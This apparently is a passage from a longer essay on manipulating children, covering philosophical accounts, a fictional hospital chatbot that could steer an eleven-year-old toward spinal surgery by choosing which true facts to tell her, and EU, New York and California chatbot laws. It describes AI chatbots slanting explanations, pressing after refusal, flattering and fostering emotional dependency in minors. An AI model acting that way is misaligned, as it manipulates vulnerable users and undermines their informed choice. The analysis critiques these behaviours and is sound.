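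Schroeder argues that parents are special because they have a committed relationship with the child that they expect to last, and because they influence who she becomes. When his seven-year-old daughter said she wanted to write a book with him, he kept the project going with late bedtimes and some pressure. Otherwise, she would probably have forgotten it. Some weeks later, she was pressing him to work on it. By then the ambition was her own, and he thinks his earlier pressure had supported her autonomy by helping her make it her own.

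The boy's mother is making a similar bet that he will come to be glad of the treatment, but unlike the stranger, she will be there to see whether he is and to change course if he isn't. Grandparents, teachers and coaches fall in between, as perhaps does a pediatrician who has known the boy since birth. This also explains why parents have less latitude as their children grow up, since they have less time and opportunity left to shape them.

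The theory uncomfortably seems to give parents more license the more influence they have. A father who trains his son to be obedient may succeed so well that the son is grateful for it. Schroeder admits that parents can lose the bet, that taking it recklessly may wrong a child, and that they can also wrong her in other ways, such as by teaching her distorted values or that she has an inferior place in society. These concessions are necessary, but they mean that the relationship can't be all that matters. Influence without commitment isn't enough either. A companion app may talk to a child every day for years, but its maker can close it down whenever it stops making money.

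Greenspan also thinks the relationship matters, but she explains why in terms of fairness. On her view, manipulation is objectionable when someone takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice. How much is fair depends partly on the manipulator's role. A teacher may pretend to be more enthusiastic about a subject than she is, because people expect teachers to motivate their students, and a friend may steer someone's thoughts away from his troubles. A mother's role includes getting her son to take medicine he needs, but the man in the waiting room has no such role.

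Greenspan discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's test, under which trust is appropriate if it would survive knowing what the other person was relying on. The promise of swimming passes, because the boy would hardly mind learning ten years later that his mother had used his love of swimming out of worry for him. He might very much mind the pudding, or learning that she had mainly wanted a quieter house. Greenspan thinks an influence can pass this test and still be unfair. One of her examples is a boss who made employees talk as if they had volunteered for their tasks, so that they could not easily complain. An adult who makes the boy say he chose the tablets does something similar, and makes his assent worthless as evidence.

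It is less clear who sets the terms between parents and children. The boy never negotiated with his mother and cannot leave, whereas friends can change what they expect of each other or drift apart. The fairness of her influence therefore has to come from the purpose of her role, which is to look after him until he can look after himself. On that basis, Greenspan's account implies much the same about the swimming trip as Schroeder's, though it is stricter about breaches of trust that turn out well.

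Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, concludes that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. Most philosophers say that it is wrong because it damages or bypasses the target's reasoning, but Gibert replies that people often do this without wronging anyone. In her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap, and a basketball player taunts an opponent into taking bad shots.

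This approach is attractive in cases involving children because we can ask what others may do to an eight-year-old without first deciding how well he reasons. The stranger interferes with the boy's medical care, which is for his parents and doctor to manage. His mother does not, so her offer infringes no right. Cummings and Mercurio hold that a child has a right to be informed and to take part in decisions as far as his age and mental state allow. If so, the boy's mother infringes that right by hiding the drug in the pudding, even though she has the authority to give it to him.

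But Gibert's view is only as clear as its list of rights. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, objects that Gibert offers no general theory of these rights and adds one when an example requires it. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly wants to date Tom and truthfully tells him that her rival has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly think he has no chance with the rival. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled, which Parmer finds suspiciously convenient. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert needs to explain why they are all mistaken about what bothers them. People disagree even more about which rights children have. Someone who denies that an eight-year-old has a right to know what is in his pudding can accept Gibert's view and still hide the drug there.

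English courts have also struggled to decide how far parents may deceive a child. In 2025 a High Court judge heard the case of a 14-year-old boy from London whose parents had tricked him into going to Ghana because they feared he was being drawn into crime. According to Solicitors Journal's *Gillick competent minors and parental authority*, the judge ruled that the parents had acted within their parental responsibility, although he accepted that they had broken the boy's trust. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision later that year, so it is not a legal precedent for deceiving a teenager.

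Nurses and other hospital staff have less freedom than parents to influence a child. A nurse who promises the boy a sticker for holding still is acting within the job his parents and the hospital have given her, which lasts only as long as the procedure. She could not offer him a weekend at the pool to keep taking a drug, or ask him not to tell his mother about a side effect. A chatbot that prepares children for an operation would presumably have no more freedom than she does.

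## A hospital chatbot and an eleven-year-old's surgery: steering with true information

*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) uses a fictional case to examine whether a chatbot could help children take part in decisions about their treatment. Emily is eleven and has scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. After two years in a brace her curve has grown, and her surgeons recommend a spinal fusion, which would join some of the bones in her back. Emily loves gymnastics and is afraid of losing her flexibility, but she says little at appointments. Her father wants the operation, and her mother would rather continue with the brace.

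In the story, the hospital gives the family a chatbot to use at home. Emily asks it whether she will be able to carry her school backpack, and it helps her write a list of questions for her surgeon. It also shares stories from other young people who have had the operation. Her parents use it separately to ask about their own worries, and the medical team can read the transcripts. After several weeks the family agrees to the surgery.

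In this story, a chatbot could win Emily's agreement by choosing which true things to tell her. Nobody lies to her, pleads with her or hides anything in her food.

### Three levels of authority

Allen and colleagues base their proposal on the law of England and Wales, including its test of Gillick competence. Clinicians, not the chatbot, would apply the test.

| Patient | Who decides about treatment | Who agrees to the use of the chatbot | Parents' access to the conversations |
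|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16, not Gillick competent | Parents, or a court if there is a dispute | Parents | A child who wants to keep something private talks to the pediatrician |
| Under 16, Gillick competent | The young person, though parents or a court may override a refusal | Parents | The young person decides |
| Aged 16 or 17 | The young person, unless found to lack capacity | The young person | The young person decides |

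Emily, whose assent the doctors are seeking, presumably belongs in the top row. The middle row has a practical problem, because a 15-year-old who wants contraception without her parents' knowledge could hardly ask their permission to discuss it with a chatbot.

When a family disagrees, the chatbot should record who disagrees about what, flag cases that may need a court, and leave people to resolve the dispute. It could also help a parent who cannot come to appointments. The law usually requires only one parent's permission, so the other can easily end up with little say. Allen and colleagues do not claim that a chatbot would be neutral, and they warn that it could worsen a quarrel if each parent reads the same information as support for their own side.

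The chatbot would begin by telling Emily that her pediatrician can read what she writes. If she asked it to keep something from her parents, it would suggest that she talk to the pediatrician and alert the team itself. It would also look for signs of trouble, such as repeated questions about one risk, or a request to delete an answer after a family discussion. This monitoring could protect a child whose parents are pressing her. It would also give the hospital a detailed record of what frightens and calms her.

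### Refusal and undue influence

Emily might say no. Allen and colleagues distinguish persuading a patient before a decision from trying to reopen the decision afterward. Doctors routinely explain benefits and risks to adults and try to answer their objections, but they do not usually press a competent adult who has made an informed refusal. The paper suggests treating young people who can decide for themselves much the same way. Emily's refusal is harder to handle because doctors also have a duty to see that she gets the treatment she needs. The chatbot's role would be to record her reasons, explain the consequences without pressure, and leave the rest to clinicians.

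The paper gives several reasons for not letting the chatbot do more. Unlike a surgeon, who has other patients to see, a chatbot could raise the operation again every evening until Emily gave in. Children's greater trust in AI systems adds to the risk. Chatbots also have a limited grasp of people's feelings, so one might keep giving a mother details that are making her more anxious.

Allen and colleagues say that repeated prompting after a refusal would probably be coercion. But they define coercion as requiring threats or force, so "pressure" is a better word for a chatbot that only keeps asking. Their definition of manipulation matters more. They describe it as managing information or exploiting biases "to serve the manipulator's ends rather than supporting autonomous choice". A hospital that manages information for Emily's own good might think this does not apply to it. The paper's design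 principles call for clear, accurate information without pressure, but a chatbot could arguably meet that standard and still steer her toward surgery.

### Two true explanations

Suppose Emily asks whether she will be able to do gymnastics after the operation. A hospital that wanted her to understand might have the chatbot give this candid answer:

> The operation joins some of the bones in your back, so that part won't bend any more. You can probably play sports again within a year, but some gymnastics moves may be hard or impossible. In one study of 42 young athletes, 25 got back to their old level or higher and 17 didn't. Without the operation, your curve will probably keep getting worse. Which moves would you miss most? Your surgeon can tell you more about those.

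A hospital that wanted her to say yes might prefer a reassuring one:

> The operation nearly always stops the curve from getting much worse. Most people are back at school within a couple of months, and many go back to the sports they love. One girl who had it now swims for her school. Your brace hasn't stopped the curve, and without the operation it will probably keep getting worse. Your dad and your surgeons all think the operation is the best choice.

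The figures in the candid answer come from a 2012 study of spinal fusion patients by Peter Fabricant and colleagues. If the swimmer exists, everything in the reassuring answer is also true. That answer is about as long as the candid one and no easier to understand, but it leaves out what Emily most needs to know, which is that part of her back will stop bending. The phrase "the sports they love" invites her to think of gymnastics. The hospital chose a girl who swims as its example, though it could have chosen one who had to give up the balance beam. The answer also mentions Emily's father's opinion but not her mother's.

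Emily may well conclude that she can return to gymnastics much as before. This already counts as manipulation on the trickery account, because true statements have given her a false belief. Or she may form no belief about it and not think about flexibility when she says yes.

The candid answer isn't neutral either, since it opens with the bad news and an equally honest writer might have opened with the worsening curve. It differs because the hospital chose what to include in order to answer her question, whatever she then decided.

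### Reasoning turned against itself

On several recent accounts, a manipulator makes people respond badly to their reasons, and can do this without bypassing their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. The reassuring answer makes Emily's deliberation worse, but it consists mostly of relevant facts, which are not obviously nonrational means. Hanna's account therefore applies more easily to the anecdote about the swimmer than to the omission of the fact about her back.

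Moti Gorin's account fits better. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons normally. We can test for this by changing the facts of the case. If Emily played chess instead, an honest chatbot would say less about flexibility. If her curve were mild, it would say more about waiting. A chatbot set up to get her agreement would change its answer only if a different one were more likely to persuade her. The surgeons' recommendation tracks reasons, but what the chatbot then tells Emily does not, so the hospital could not defend the whole process by saying that its surgeons had good reasons to recommend the operation.

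Renzo (2021) explains in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* why manipulators need their targets to reason. Hitting someone on the head also stops him from acting on his reasons, but nobody would call it manipulation. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to paint the fence because Tom pretends to enjoy it. Likewise, the chatbot tells Emily that the brace has failed, the curve is getting worse and other people go back to sport, and she sensibly concludes that she should have the operation. A four-year-old might not follow these steps and might just say no. Children may therefore become easier to steer in this way as they learn to reason, even as they get harder to fool with a cartoon tiger, which helps explain why someone with partly formed reasoning can be so open to manipulation.

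Renzo also thinks that people can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, Emily could have been manipulated even if she needed the operation, which is the defense a hospital would naturally give. She may have agreed because she expected to be back on the beam by spring.

This case again raises the question of which reasons count as a child's. At eleven, gymnastics may matter to her more than anything else, but at forty she may be very glad of a straighter back. The hospital could say that the chatbot's reassuring answer brings her closer to reasons she will have later and cannot yet feel, and Noggle's idea that adults should represent a child's future self gives this some support. But the argument supports performing the operation, which her parents can authorize without her agreement. It does not justify steering her. Her own answer is useful mainly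 because it shows the adults what she wants and fears, and they learn very little from it if the hospital has engineered it. She will also find out about her back within weeks, just when her physiotherapist needs her to trust what the hospital says.

### Survival rates, mortality rates and crowded trains

The same fact can affect people differently depending on its wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those given the chances of surviving, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the equivalent chances of dying. Emily's chatbot could likewise say that 25 of the 42 athletes returned to their old level, or that 17 did not.

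Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to help people choose better. Quoting the survival rate instead of the death rate because it makes patients more willing to have an operation they need would be a nudge. Some defenders of nudging say this cannot be manipulative, because a doctor has to present the figures somehow, and even if she gives both she has to give one first.

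The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

The reply is partly convincing, but the doctor still has to choose her words. She could give both figures, or use whichever helps the patient understand. A chatbot could show Emily a picture of 42 gymnasts with 25 colored in. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic found in 2010 that such visual aids reduced the effect of framing on adults.

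Chatbots also make Jones's kind of bump easier. A surgeon usually frames the figures out of habit. A hospital with a chatbot could try fifty wordings on thousands of families and keep the one that most often led them to agree. Nobody would have to write anything misleading or know why the chosen wording worked.

### Leaving out a true fact

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for persuading someone with good arguments while holding back a true fact. In the paper's example, Anna is defending a pro-choice view of abortion to Bob. She keeps quiet about some facts of fetal development because she thinks he would wrongly count them against her. Breakey sets five conditions:

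- the persuader wants someone to accept a conclusion
- she sincerely thinks it true and justified
- she knows a true fact that the other person might take as evidence against it
- she deliberately leaves the fact out because she fears it would mislead him
- he has no compelling reason to expect this of her

The reassuring answer meets all five conditions if the hospital sincerely believes in the operation and leaves out the stiffness because it thinks an eleven-year-old will give it too much weight. The last condition excludes many people who argue one side of a case, since jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them and customers expect a salesman to praise his goods. Emily has no such warning about a chatbot that the hospital has offered her to answer her questions.

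Breakey's account does allow the chatbot to emphasize the worsening curve by putting it first and spending most of its time on it, provided it does not make the stiffness easy to miss. Lack of time is also an excuse, but a weaker one in long or repeated conversations, so a surgeon with ten minutes can sometimes use it, while a chatbot that talks to Emily for several weeks cannot.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation disrespects people's consent, their ability to think for themselves and their control over their own lives. Emily has these abilities only in part, so the argument applies less fully to her than to Bob. But rational manipulation also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because, like much advertising to small children, it depends on the target's ignorance. If the chatbot told Emily it had left out something about her back that might make her say no, she would certainly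 ask what it was.

### Simplifying for a child

Any explanation for a child leaves out a lot. Emily doesn't need to know what the screws are made of, and few people would accuse a doctor of manipulation for not telling her. Breakey's conditions allow such omissions because they cover only facts that someone leaves out for fear of how the listener will react. But outsiders cannot see why a hospital left something out, and its staff may not be honest with themselves about the reason.

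A practical check is to compare how hard the included and omitted facts are to understand. Most five-year-olds could understand "that part won't bend any more". It is harder to grasp how a curve may progress over many years. If an explanation keeps difficult facts that favor surgery and drops easy ones that count against it, the hospital can't plausibly say it was only simplifying.

Allen and colleagues give a good example for this check, though they present it for another purpose. They had ChatGPT explain an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera on a thin tube, to an eight-year-old and to a twelve-year-old. The version for the older child says that the doctor may take a small sample and that most people don't feel pain. The version for the younger child leaves out the sample and says that the procedure "doesn't hurt at all". Leaving out the sample may be fair simplification,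 but an eight-year-old knows what "most" means, so simplification doesn't justify turning "most people" into a promise. Presumably nobody was trying to get a child to agree to anything, so a chatbot can slant an explanation without its users wanting it to.

Some facts are easy to understand but frightening. A very small number of children die during or after major surgery, and many doctors would not bring this up with an eleven-year-old. Leaving it out favors the operation, so the check would flag the omission, but it still seems defensible if her parents know the risk and the chatbot answers truthfully when she asks. Her parents can weigh that small risk for her. They are much less able to judge how much she would miss doing back walkovers, and she can't tell them unless she knows she may have to give them up.

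The hospital could also show the explanation to someone who hopes for the opposite decision, such as Emily's mother. She would notice at once that it says nothing about stiffness. She might also ask for details that would only scare her daughter, so a clinician would still have to judge what to include. But such a reader can catch one-sided omissions that the surgeons, who are sure of their recommendation, may no longer notice.

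### What the trials have measured

Many children know so little about their surgery beforehand that even a mediocre chatbot might help. *Perioperative period from a pediatric perspective* surveyed 126 surgical patients with an average age of nearly ten. Fewer than half had received information beforehand, and 28 did not know they were going to have an operation.

The best evidence on chatbots and consent comes from adults. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than those who had only a physician's explanation, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. In a simulated consultation with GPT-4 about surgery, 71% of participants felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected.

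In pediatrics, researchers have so far mostly tested these tools on parents. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, gave 14 parents of children in intensive care ten minutes each with a chatbot that had information from their child's medical record. The study was done to prepare for a randomized trial and had no comparison group. *Enhancing the Informed Consent Process in Pediatric Surgery* reports that a smartphone app improved parents' knowledge and reduced anxiety before the operation. This app was not a chatbot, and families received it only after discussing consent with the surgical team, so it had less opportunity to steer them.

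Work with children themselves has focused on fear. Tosun Söner, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Preoperative Visual Explanation on Anxiety in Children*, ran a randomized trial of visual explanations before surgery. *Effectiveness of a multicomponent perioperative preparation programme* describes another trial, of clown-themed preparation for 128 children aged three to six. Their guardians signed consent forms, and the children expressed their own "consent" by choosing a favorite clown toy. A child who picks a toy may not know that she has agreed to anything.

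No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot helps a child decide about her own treatment, and none of these studies seems to have measured undue influence. Scores for understanding and anxiety would not reveal such influence, because after the reassuring answer Emily would probably be calm, and she could correctly answer any question about what the chatbot had told her.

Counting how many people agree would be no better. In *Digital animation as a tool to enhance informed consent*, Mancell, Lavelle and colleagues (2025) studied an animation for parents whose babies had a serious liver disease and were eligible for a clinical trial. Among other things, they compared recruitment before and after they introduced the animation. A rise in recruitment could mean that parents understood the trial better, or that they found the animation appealing.

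Researchers could measure undue influence more directly by giving some children a candid explanation of an imaginary operation and others a reassuring one, then asking each child for the best reason to refuse it. They could ask real patients a year after surgery whether life was what they had expected. They could also study decisions in which doctors consider two treatments equally good. If the chatbot is only informing children, gymnasts and swimmers should sometimes choose different treatments. If nearly all of them choose the one the hospital prefers, the chatbot is probably steering them.

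## European and New York law on AI systems that address minors

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, would restrict designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, will bar companies from offering minors twelve listed chatbot features, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

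The same sentence can be legal under one of these laws and illegal under another. If a chatbot tells a ten-year-old who is going to bed "I'll be lonely", the AI Act would probably permit it, the KIDS Act might forbid it as part of a pattern, and New York's law forbids it outright.

### The AI Act: exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers subliminal techniques, which fit the bypassing account of manipulation, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, which mostly fit the trickery account. But it applies only where the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and a four-year-old has little of that ability to begin with.

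Article 5(1)(b) drops this condition, which makes it easier to apply to children. To show that a company has broken it, a regulator has to establish that:

- a person or group is vulnerable because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation
- the AI system exploits this vulnerability
- it does so with "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour" of someone affected
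- the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else

The words "or the effect" mean that the regulator need not prove intent. Under the Act's preamble, a company can break the ban without intending any harm, though distortion caused by outside factors beyond its control may not count. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, describes Article 5 in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* as prohibiting "purposefully manipulative techniques". The word "purposefully" appears only in Article 5(1)(a), so a chatbot that learned to flatter children as a side effect of its training could still fall under Article 5(1)(b).

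The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the Act. They include several provisions that the children's charity 5Rights had proposed, according to its *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*.

The guidelines define exploiting a vulnerability as using it in a way that harms the vulnerable person or others, so an app that adapts its lessons to a child's short attention span does not exploit her. This definition resembles the version of the vulnerability account that requires a weakness to be used against the person who has it. Vulnerability due to age covers both children and older people. Loneliness does not count as a relevant "social situation" because anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(b) therefore protects a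 lonely 12-year-old because of her age, but does not protect a lonely 40-year-old man.

One example in the guidelines is a talking toy that keeps children interested by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyzes each child's behavior and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. According to the guidelines, systems that simulate human emotions may foster unhealthy attachment in children and interfere with their social development.

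The toy with the dangerous challenges is the easiest of these to prosecute, because a child who climbs a bookcase may well fall. The warning about attachment is much harder to act on. Significant harm can be psychological and can build up over time, so a year of late nights caused by the message "I'll be lonely" might qualify, though one such night does not. But a regulator needs a plausible causal link from the system to the child's behavior and from that behavior to the harm, which will be hard to show without long-term studies.

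If Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who died after setting out to meet a flirtatious chatbot, had lived in the EU, his age, stroke and death would have satisfied most of the conditions. Exploitation would have been the doubtful one, because the chatbot does not seem to have singled him out. A regulator could argue that it exploited his confusion by continuing the conversation after he mentioned it, even if nobody had designed it to look for confused people.

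*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which law students at Sciences Po produced with the European consumer organization BEUC, examined Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It finds that the ban is of limited use against AI companions because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative. It also criticizes the harm threshold for often leaving out psychological harm. The guidelines do include such harm, so the problem is probably more in proving the harm than in defining it. The threshold also has a purpose, since companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be disproportionate for making a child feel briefly guilty.

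### The KIDS Act: emotional dependency

The KIDS Act is still a proposal. The European Commission took comments until November 26, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and will pass a summary to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Both must agree on a text before it becomes law, and they may change the proposal substantially.

In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, pointed out that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. Article 14 would fill that gap. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

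According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), Article 14(1)(a) targets design features and behavior that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would still allow a friendly chatbot that a child is fond of. It covers companion chatbots and general ones such as ChatGPT, provided minors can use them.

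This rule depends on how the relationship is likely to change the child, whether or not the chatbot deceives her, presses her or hides anything, so none of the main accounts of manipulation quite matches it. The closest is the vulnerability account, though the rule adds a concern for abilities she has yet to develop. The rule also fits Xu and colleagues' worry that harm can build up over many pleasant conversations. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless by itself, but after some months she may turn to the chatbot instead of to people.

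It is hard to say when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh suggests signs such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Companies would have to evaluate the risk before launch and monitor it afterward, but micro and small businesses would be exempt from monitoring. This exemption is odd, since dependency mostly appears after launch and a small company's chatbot can cause it as easily as a large one's.

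Existing evidence would not help a company much with its prediction. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Of those who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed. But as Galissaire acknowledges, this may be because unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out a companion.

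Article 14(1)(b) would stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. The reason given in the proposal is that long-term memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Other provisions would prohibit social networks and games from automatically turning on a built-in chatbot, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it.

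### New York: twelve restricted features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. The Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, despite significant opposition from technology and business groups. The law covers generative AI systems that hold continuing conversations, so it applies to general assistants as well as companions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text as passed, defines a feature as unsafe if the system does any of the following "at any point" in a conversation:

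| What the chatbot does | Closest account of manipulation |
|---|---|
| (a) Suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Trickery |
| (b) States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her | Trickery |
| (c) Presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal | Trickery for opinions, pressure for appeals |
| (d) Flatters the user or is sycophantic | Exploiting vulnerability |
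| (e) Brings up the user's emotions beyond directly answering her | Exploiting vulnerability |
| (f) Uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session | Exploiting vulnerability |
| (g) Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings | Trickery |
| (h) Simulates companionship or deceives minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Mostly trickery |
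| (i) Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | None (harmful content) |
| (j) Encourages secrecy, isolation, or not seeking help from suitable adults or professionals | Exploiting vulnerability |
| (k) Puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | None directly |
| (l) Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material | None (harmful content) |

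The law mostly follows the trickery account but avoids its problem of whose standard decides. It defines "deceptive as to minors" by what tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. If a robot told a child that it had missed her, the company therefore could not defend this by arguing that any adult would know better, or that the company sincerely thought attachment was good for her.

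The law also restricts make-believe, because category (a) includes posing as a fictional character who is alive. A chatbot can probably narrate a bedtime adventure legally, but it cannot play the pirate captain, even if the child invented him and knows he isn't real. This seems too broad, since a rule that let the chatbot play the captain would protect the child nearly as well if it required a straight answer whenever the child stepped out of the game.

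The list is surprisingly narrow in another respect. A chatbot may not tell a child "I'll be lonely", but it apparently may say that the hidden door in their story has just begun to open, although De Freitas and colleagues found such hints more effective than pleas. The attorney general could perhaps add these hints to the list for cases where the chatbot has nothing to reveal, since they would deceive the child, but they would remain legal where it does. Telling a child "your mum won't mind" would also be legal, unless it amounted to encouraging secrecy. The list also does not cover a hospital chatbot that steers a child toward surgery by choosing which true facts to tell her.

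### California and other states

California's new law, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, along with risk assessments and independent audits, according to the consultant Markus Brinsa in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). A company that had tested how its chatbot answers goodbyes, and removed nearly all the pleas to stay that it found, could probably defend itself if one slipped through. A single plea might break New York's law, which forbids the behavior and does not mention the company's precautions.

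California's approach resembles ordinary negligence law more than any account of manipulation. It suits chatbots well, since nobody can foresee every sentence they will produce. But a company can test a product extensively and still sell one that makes children miserable, and a parent would find it hard to tell this from an audit report.

SB 1119 builds on a 2025 California law, SB 243, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. SB 243 requires reminders that the chatbot is an AI and suggestions that the child take a break, and it lets injured people sue. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging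 self-harm, among other things.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that most state laws follow the "reasonable measures" model for minors. Connecticut's law is closer to AB 1064 because it forbids offering minors a chatbot whose capacity for certain harmful interactions is reasonably foreseeable. Washington requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Of these rules, only Washington's directly addresses the falsehood in Wongbandue's case.

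### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks whether New York's law would let a chatbot say "I'm proud of you for telling me that" to a child. Brinsa, who reports the example, thinks the remark could be either encouragement or prohibited flattery.

Suppose a nine-year-old tells a chatbot that an older boy takes her lunch money, and the chatbot replies that it is proud of her for speaking up. This reply may break several of New York's rules at once. It suggests that the chatbot feels pride, which is a human emotion. It arguably implies a relationship too, since people are usually proud of their own children, pupils or friends. It might also count as flattery, which the law does not define. In ordinary English, flattery is excessive or insincere praise, and praising a frightened child for speaking up is not excessive. But a company's lawyers may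 not want to rely on the ordinary meaning, because each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

Under the KIDS Act, a chatbot telling a girl that it is proud of her would matter only as part of a design likely to create dependency. A chatbot that said this every evening and gave her little reason to tell anyone else her news might have such a design. Under California's law, the company would have to show that it had taken sensible precautions. The AI Act would not apply unless the praise led her into serious harm.

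A chatbot can support a child who discloses abuse without saying it is proud of her. Child protection charities advise adults to tell such a child that she has done the right thing by telling. A chatbot could say this too, and then ask whether there is a teacher she trusts. This reply is just as warm and makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings. Children therefore lose little under New York's rule in this case if companies write the replacement reply carefully. If companies don't, children may get something like the toy Gabbo's reminder about its guidelines.

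### The forgotten peanut allergy

In the Future of Privacy Forum's other, more serious example, a child tells a chatbot she is allergic to peanuts and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains them. New York's law may bar the chatbot from using her earlier statement to warn her.

The text supports this reading. Category (f) covers information about a user's physical health and applies to anything she said in an earlier session. It has no exception for safety and applies regardless of why the chatbot uses the information. The law also does not define "session", so a child who closes the app for dinner and reopens it afterward may have started a new one.

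Companies could work around the rule in this case. The chatbot could tell everyone who asks about the candy bar that it contains peanuts, and ask whether they have any allergies. Parents could perhaps enter the allergy in the settings, since the rule covers only information "acquired from the user" and a parent is arguably not the user. Still, a children's safety law should not make companies look for workarounds to warn a child about peanuts.

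A despairing teenager is harder to protect by such means. If he tells a chatbot at midnight that he wants to die and comes back the following afternoon to ask about homework, the chatbot may not be allowed to treat him any differently. An older New York law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, and S9051B expressly leaves that law in place. But detecting a new warning sign is not the same as remembering an old one. The KIDS Act handles both the allergy and the despair better, because it allows a chatbot to use earlier conversations when safety requires it. (To make use of this exception the company would have to store the conversations, which somewhat weakens the protection for privacy.)

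Supporters of the memory limit can reply that a chatbot that remembers what frightens or comforts a child can exploit her far more easily. A stranger who remembered every sad thing a child had told him, and brought it up whenever she wanted to leave, would alarm any parent. The limit removes this opportunity without requiring anyone to prove manipulation. But it doesn't stop a chatbot from exploiting what a child told it five minutes ago. It would also apparently apply to Emily's hospital chatbot, unless the hospital could qualify for one of the law's exceptions for narrow business uses. The chatbot would then have to forget each evening that Emily is afraid of losing gymnastics. The most sensible amendment would probably be to copy the European exception for safety and add one for medical care.

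### Vagueness and free speech

Critics say companies cannot tell what New York's law forbids. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law's phrase "at any point" may make a company liable for a single unexpected output. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and says its vague language raises First Amendment concerns.

Part of the answer is that only the attorney general can enforce the law, whereas an earlier draft also let individuals sue. The attorney general has limited staff, so is unlikely to sue a company over one kind remark, and can issue regulations defining flattery. The KIDS Act is arguably vaguer, because "likely to create emotional dependencies" requires a prediction, while New York's phrase "experiences human emotions" describes something anyone can look for in a transcript. The drawback is that New York's rules are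 clear about pirate captains mainly because they don't depend on whether a pirate captain does any harm.

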